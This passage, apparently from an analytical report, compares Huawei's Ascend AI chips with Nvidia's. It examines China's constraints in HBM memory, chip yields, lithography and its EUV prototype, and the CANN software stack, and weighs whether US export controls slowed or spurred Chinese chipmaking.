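| Lithography machines | ASML | Aishengna |
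| Etching and deposition machines | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Naura |
| Making processor dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| Stacked memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

Foreign companies' lead over China is largest in lithography. ASML has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines, the type that Chinese factories use for their best chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). It is also the only supplier of the more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which it has never been allowed to sell to China. China is strongest in packaging, because foreign companies have sent this work there for decades.

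### Huawei's Ascend chips

This table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. The first three rows use figures that Blablová and Rahman (2025) collected in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and the last row uses figures from Epoch AI. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia | Number format | Huawei's speed relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
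| 2019 | Ascend 910A: 256 | V100: 125 | 16-bit | 205 percent |
| 2022 | Ascend 910B: 376 | H100: 989 | 16-bit | 38 percent |
| 2024 | Ascend 910C: 752 | B200: 2,250 | 16-bit | 33 percent |
| 2026 | Ascend 950: 2,000 | B300: 13,500 | 4-bit | 15 percent |

The 2019 comparison favors Huawei because the V100 was already two years old, and the last row is only roughly comparable because the number format changes. Blablová and Rahman concluded that Chinese chips were catching up, but they looked at the best chip from any Chinese company and started from 2018, when the gap was very large. Huawei alone has fallen further behind since 2019.

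TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910A. American sanctions then cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production lines, but Huawei still obtained millions of TSMC dies. TSMC had officially made them for another Chinese company, Sophgo, but people who examined them found that they matched the dies in the Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules.

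The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC dies and shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 (The Decoder, *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). A 910C contains two dies, so the stockpile alone could have supplied all of those chips. Engineers who took a 910C apart found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Much of the growth in Huawei's output up to 2025 therefore came from foreign parts, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make.

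The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C does, and it has less computing power by Epoch AI's measure, which counts a 910C as about 0.76 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5. Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because too many of the larger dies would have been faulty if SMIC had made them.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips. On paper, it is 1.8 times as fast as an Nvidia system with 72 B200s, but it uses over five times as many chips. A newer system will link 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Data moving between distant chips in that system will have to pass through shared connections that may be congested, so its real speed will depend heavily on the software. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge it.

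Huawei has brought forward the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960. In September 2025 it planned to release the chip at the end of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A year later it announced one version, the 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027 and another, the 960PR, for the third, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei says each generation will have roughly twice the computing power of the one before, but it did not explain how it would make enough of the chips.

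### How many dies survive

Yield is the share of dies that work. At a yield of 40 percent, a factory has to start 250 dies to get 100 good ones, whereas at 90 percent it needs only 111. Blablová and Rahman report yields below 50 percent for SMIC and about 90 percent for TSMC on comparable 7-nanometre processes. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.)

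Losses multiply when a chip has several parts. An Ascend 950 has two processor dies, so 100 chips need 200 good dies. At a 40 percent yield, the factory has to start 500 dies to get them. If one package in five also fails, it has to start 625.

Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−DA)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70 percent. The same defect rate would give a yield of 35 percent at 400 square millimetres, 18 percent at 665 and 12 percent at 800.

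A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres or 80 dies of 665 square millimetres. At these yields, it would provide about 50 good small dies or 14 good large ones. The small dies would provide more than twice as much working silicon, so at this defect rate Huawei would get more total computing power from each wafer by making smaller, weaker chips.

### Memory is the tightest limit

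SMIC probably has enough capacity for the processor dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and estimates that the Ascend line needs at most 20,000. The yields in the example suggest it needs even fewer. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million of this year's Ascends to be 950s, which would take about 4,400 wafers a month if a fifth of the packages failed.

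HBM is much scarcer. The United States banned its sale to China in December 2024, and by then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates Huawei's production for the year from the memory available:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
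| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese HBM, and even that may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, a Tom's Hardware article from around November, reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned limited production of a recent type, HBM3E, by the end of the year. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need almost a million stacks of HBM.

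The two sources also disagree about the 950PR's memory. Tom's Hardware, like Huawei, calls it HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is a cheaper type, because it supplies data only half as fast as the 910C's memory and, in a purported photograph, seems too far from the processor. If it is HBM, somebody is already making far more HBM than either source can account for. Huawei does not name the memory's supplier.

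Stacking makes high yields hard to achieve. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has a 96 percent chance of being sound, 72 percent of the stacks will work, but at 84 percent per layer only 25 percent will. These results are close to the reported yields of about 70 percent at SK hynix and 20 to 30 percent at CXMT, although real stacks also fail for other reasons.

Prices are further evidence of a shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, which is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

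As CXMT expands, memory supply should account for less of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, and computing power per gigabyte of memory for more. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for nearly 200 times the output. By 2028, its advantage in memory should fall to a factor of 11, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9, leaving a gap of about 100. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

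Wafers could also become scarce. Huawei's phone chips and Cambricon's AI chips compete for the same SMIC production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), but the AI-related demand he described was for power, memory and controller chips rather than processors like the Ascend.

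### Printing fine circuits without EUV

SMIC prints its best chips with immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print much finer lines.

A DUV machine can get around its limit by printing a layer in several exposures, for example every other line first and then the lines between them. This is called multi-patterning. Each exposure takes time and must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. If each exposure succeeds on 97 percent of dies, all four exposures of a layer succeed on only about 89 percent, and the losses grow with every layer made this way. TrendForce (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's view that multi-patterning probably lowers the yield and efficiency of SMIC's N+3 process, which makes it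 hard for Chinese chips to compete on cost.

N+3, which Epoch AI calls SMIC's best process in mass production, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent, and Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

Huawei hopes to overcome the limit by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It will use the method in phone chips for several years before the first stacked Ascend arrives in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser circuits in 2028.

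### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an EUV machine. Jacobs gives the details in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it fills almost an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers helped build it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and some of its components came from older equipment bought second-hand. It had produced EUV light but not yet a working chip. The government wants it to make one by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

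The report relied on unnamed sources, but Huawei's Richard Yu later acknowledged, in October 2026, that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex presented a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype's performance was far below what a factory needs and that experts doubted China could build a viable machine within ten years. One of them suggested that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

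A working light source is only one part of a production machine. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. If each component failed only once in 100,000 days, the machine would still break down about once a day. A laboratory can stop a prototype to repair it, but a factory machine has to print wafers around the clock with almost no variation. ASML took decades to build EUV machines that could do this, and Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that used to dominate lithography, never did.

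China's simpler DUV machines show how slow the last stage can be. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Aishengna, started producing immersion machines in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expected to ship about 130 in 2026. The Chinese machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast now looks less likely to hold, though production is still too small and the machines too untested to refute it.

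### What hired engineers could not bring with them

China has recruited foreign chip engineers since 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $430,000 to $710,000) and help buying a home. One recruit, Lin Nan, had led light-source technology at ASML. His team in China applied for eight patents on EUV light sources within 18 months, according to 최, in *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명*, a Korean article based on Reuters' investigation. Some recruits received identity cards with false names.

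The prototype's strengths and weaknesses fit this history. It can produce light, which Lin's team specialised in, but its optics lag behind the mirrors in ASML's machines. ASML buys those mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, which takes months to produce and align them. An ASML engineer may therefore know what a mirror has to do but not how to polish one.

The same problem recurs across thousands of suppliers. Chinese companies have under 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines need, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that Aishengna's machines still contain some critical Japanese parts and that delays at Chinese suppliers have held up production. Parts salvaged from old machines can help build one prototype, but each part can be used in only one machine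 at a time.

SMIC's imported DUV machines also need spare parts and service from ASML's engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would bar ASML from servicing immersion machines at SMIC, CXMT and several other Chinese companies. A foreign government could therefore make machines that have been in China for years less reliable. A Chinese supplier, even one with worse machines, would reduce this risk.

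Factories also learn by producing. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that controlling stray particles and the hydrogen inside an EUV machine takes decades of accumulated experience. Huawei's plan for LogicFolding allows for this kind of learning, because the company sells tens of millions of phones and its engineers can practise on small phone chips before they try large ones. At the defect rate assumed earlier, two untested phone dies would both work about half the time, compared with less than 2 percent of the time for two dies of 800 square millimetres.

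Chipmakers need the same kind of practical knowledge that Collins's laser builders needed, but it is spread across many companies that do not know one another's methods. Still, China knows from ASML's success that EUV lithography works, just as DeepSeek knew from o1 that reasoning models work. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, has no doubt that China can build an EUV machine and questions only how long it will take.

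### Nvidia's software

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of software that Nvidia has improved for over fifteen years. CUDA turns the operations in an AI model into instructions for the chip and coordinates many chips. Most AI software works well with it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is about twelve years younger, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers find it unstable and badly documented. A company that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt its programs and then find out why they crash or run slowly.

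Software can affect speed more than the choice of chip does. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia machine produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. The difference is almost fivefold, larger than the gap in arithmetic speed between the 910C and the B200.

Training is the hardest part, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western chips. The exceptions include iFlytek's Spark 3.5 of January 2024, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and its later reasoning model Spark X1. Huawei has also trained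 its own models on Ascends, but it used several thousand chips, while frontier developers use hundreds of thousands.

In September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models mostly on Nvidia chips but relied more on Chinese chips to run the finished models. Running a model is easier to move to new hardware than training one, because it needs fewer chips at a time and engineers can restart a failed request without losing weeks of work.

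CUDA is probably a less lasting obstacle than lithography. The Ascend 950 supports a programming style that Nvidia's chips use. Huawei has also published the code of many CANN components, so customers can fix faults themselves, and Chinese laboratories short of Nvidia chips have good reason to do so. Epoch AI expects these laboratories' experience to improve CANN but still considers the software years behind. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, Huawei counted 5,270 developers a month using its AI chip software, which is few for a company that wants to replace Nvidia.

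### Did American controls delay China or hasten it?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in May 2025 that export controls had given Chinese companies the spirit, energy and government support to develop faster, according to *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026), an article on the Indonesian site JawaPos. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly argues that the controls pushed China to build an industry that can manage without American chips. Epoch AI, however, concludes that the controls made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete.

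Sales figures provide some support for Huang. The 2026 market figures in this table come from the research firm IDC, as reported in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* gives Nvidia's share for 2025 and warns against directly comparing full-year and half-year figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China | 55 percent | 34 percent (first half) |
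| Huawei's shipments in China, first half | over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| Huawei's total production (Epoch AI) | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia's chips worldwide (Epoch AI) | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |

Huang had gone further in October 2025, saying that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95 percent to zero (TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*). That is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, although IDC did not specify which products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

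Unit counts are also a poor measure of computing power. At Epoch AI's average for 2026, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or about 680,000 if all were H200s. Huawei may therefore have supplied anywhere from half to more than three times as much computing power as Nvidia.

Some of Huawei's growth would probably have happened without American export controls. The Chinese government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 plan for AI, five years before the first controls on AI chips, and it now makes companies seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

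The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Banning sales of Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, which may well hasten Chinese production, while banning sales of EUV machines, HBM and TSMC's services takes away the means of making chips. Huawei's record suggests how much the second ban hurt it. Its 2019 chip, made in TSMC's factories, was twice as fast as Nvidia's, but Huawei's chip is now only about a seventh as fast.

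The shortage of parts currently seems to matter more than the extra customers. Huawei can't meet demand even after raising its price by 60 percent, so more orders would not produce many more chips until somebody makes more HBM. For the same reason, selling Nvidia chips to China would for now mostly add to China's computing power rather than displace Huawei's Ascend chips. If all 880,000 foreign chips that Washington approved by May 2026 arrived, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year.

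Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because revenue from current sales can pay for new factories. But not all of that revenue is due to the controls. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, partly because a memory shortage raised prices. It is now building factories to make HBM, and those profits would have helped pay for them even if Huawei had never lost access to foreign memory.
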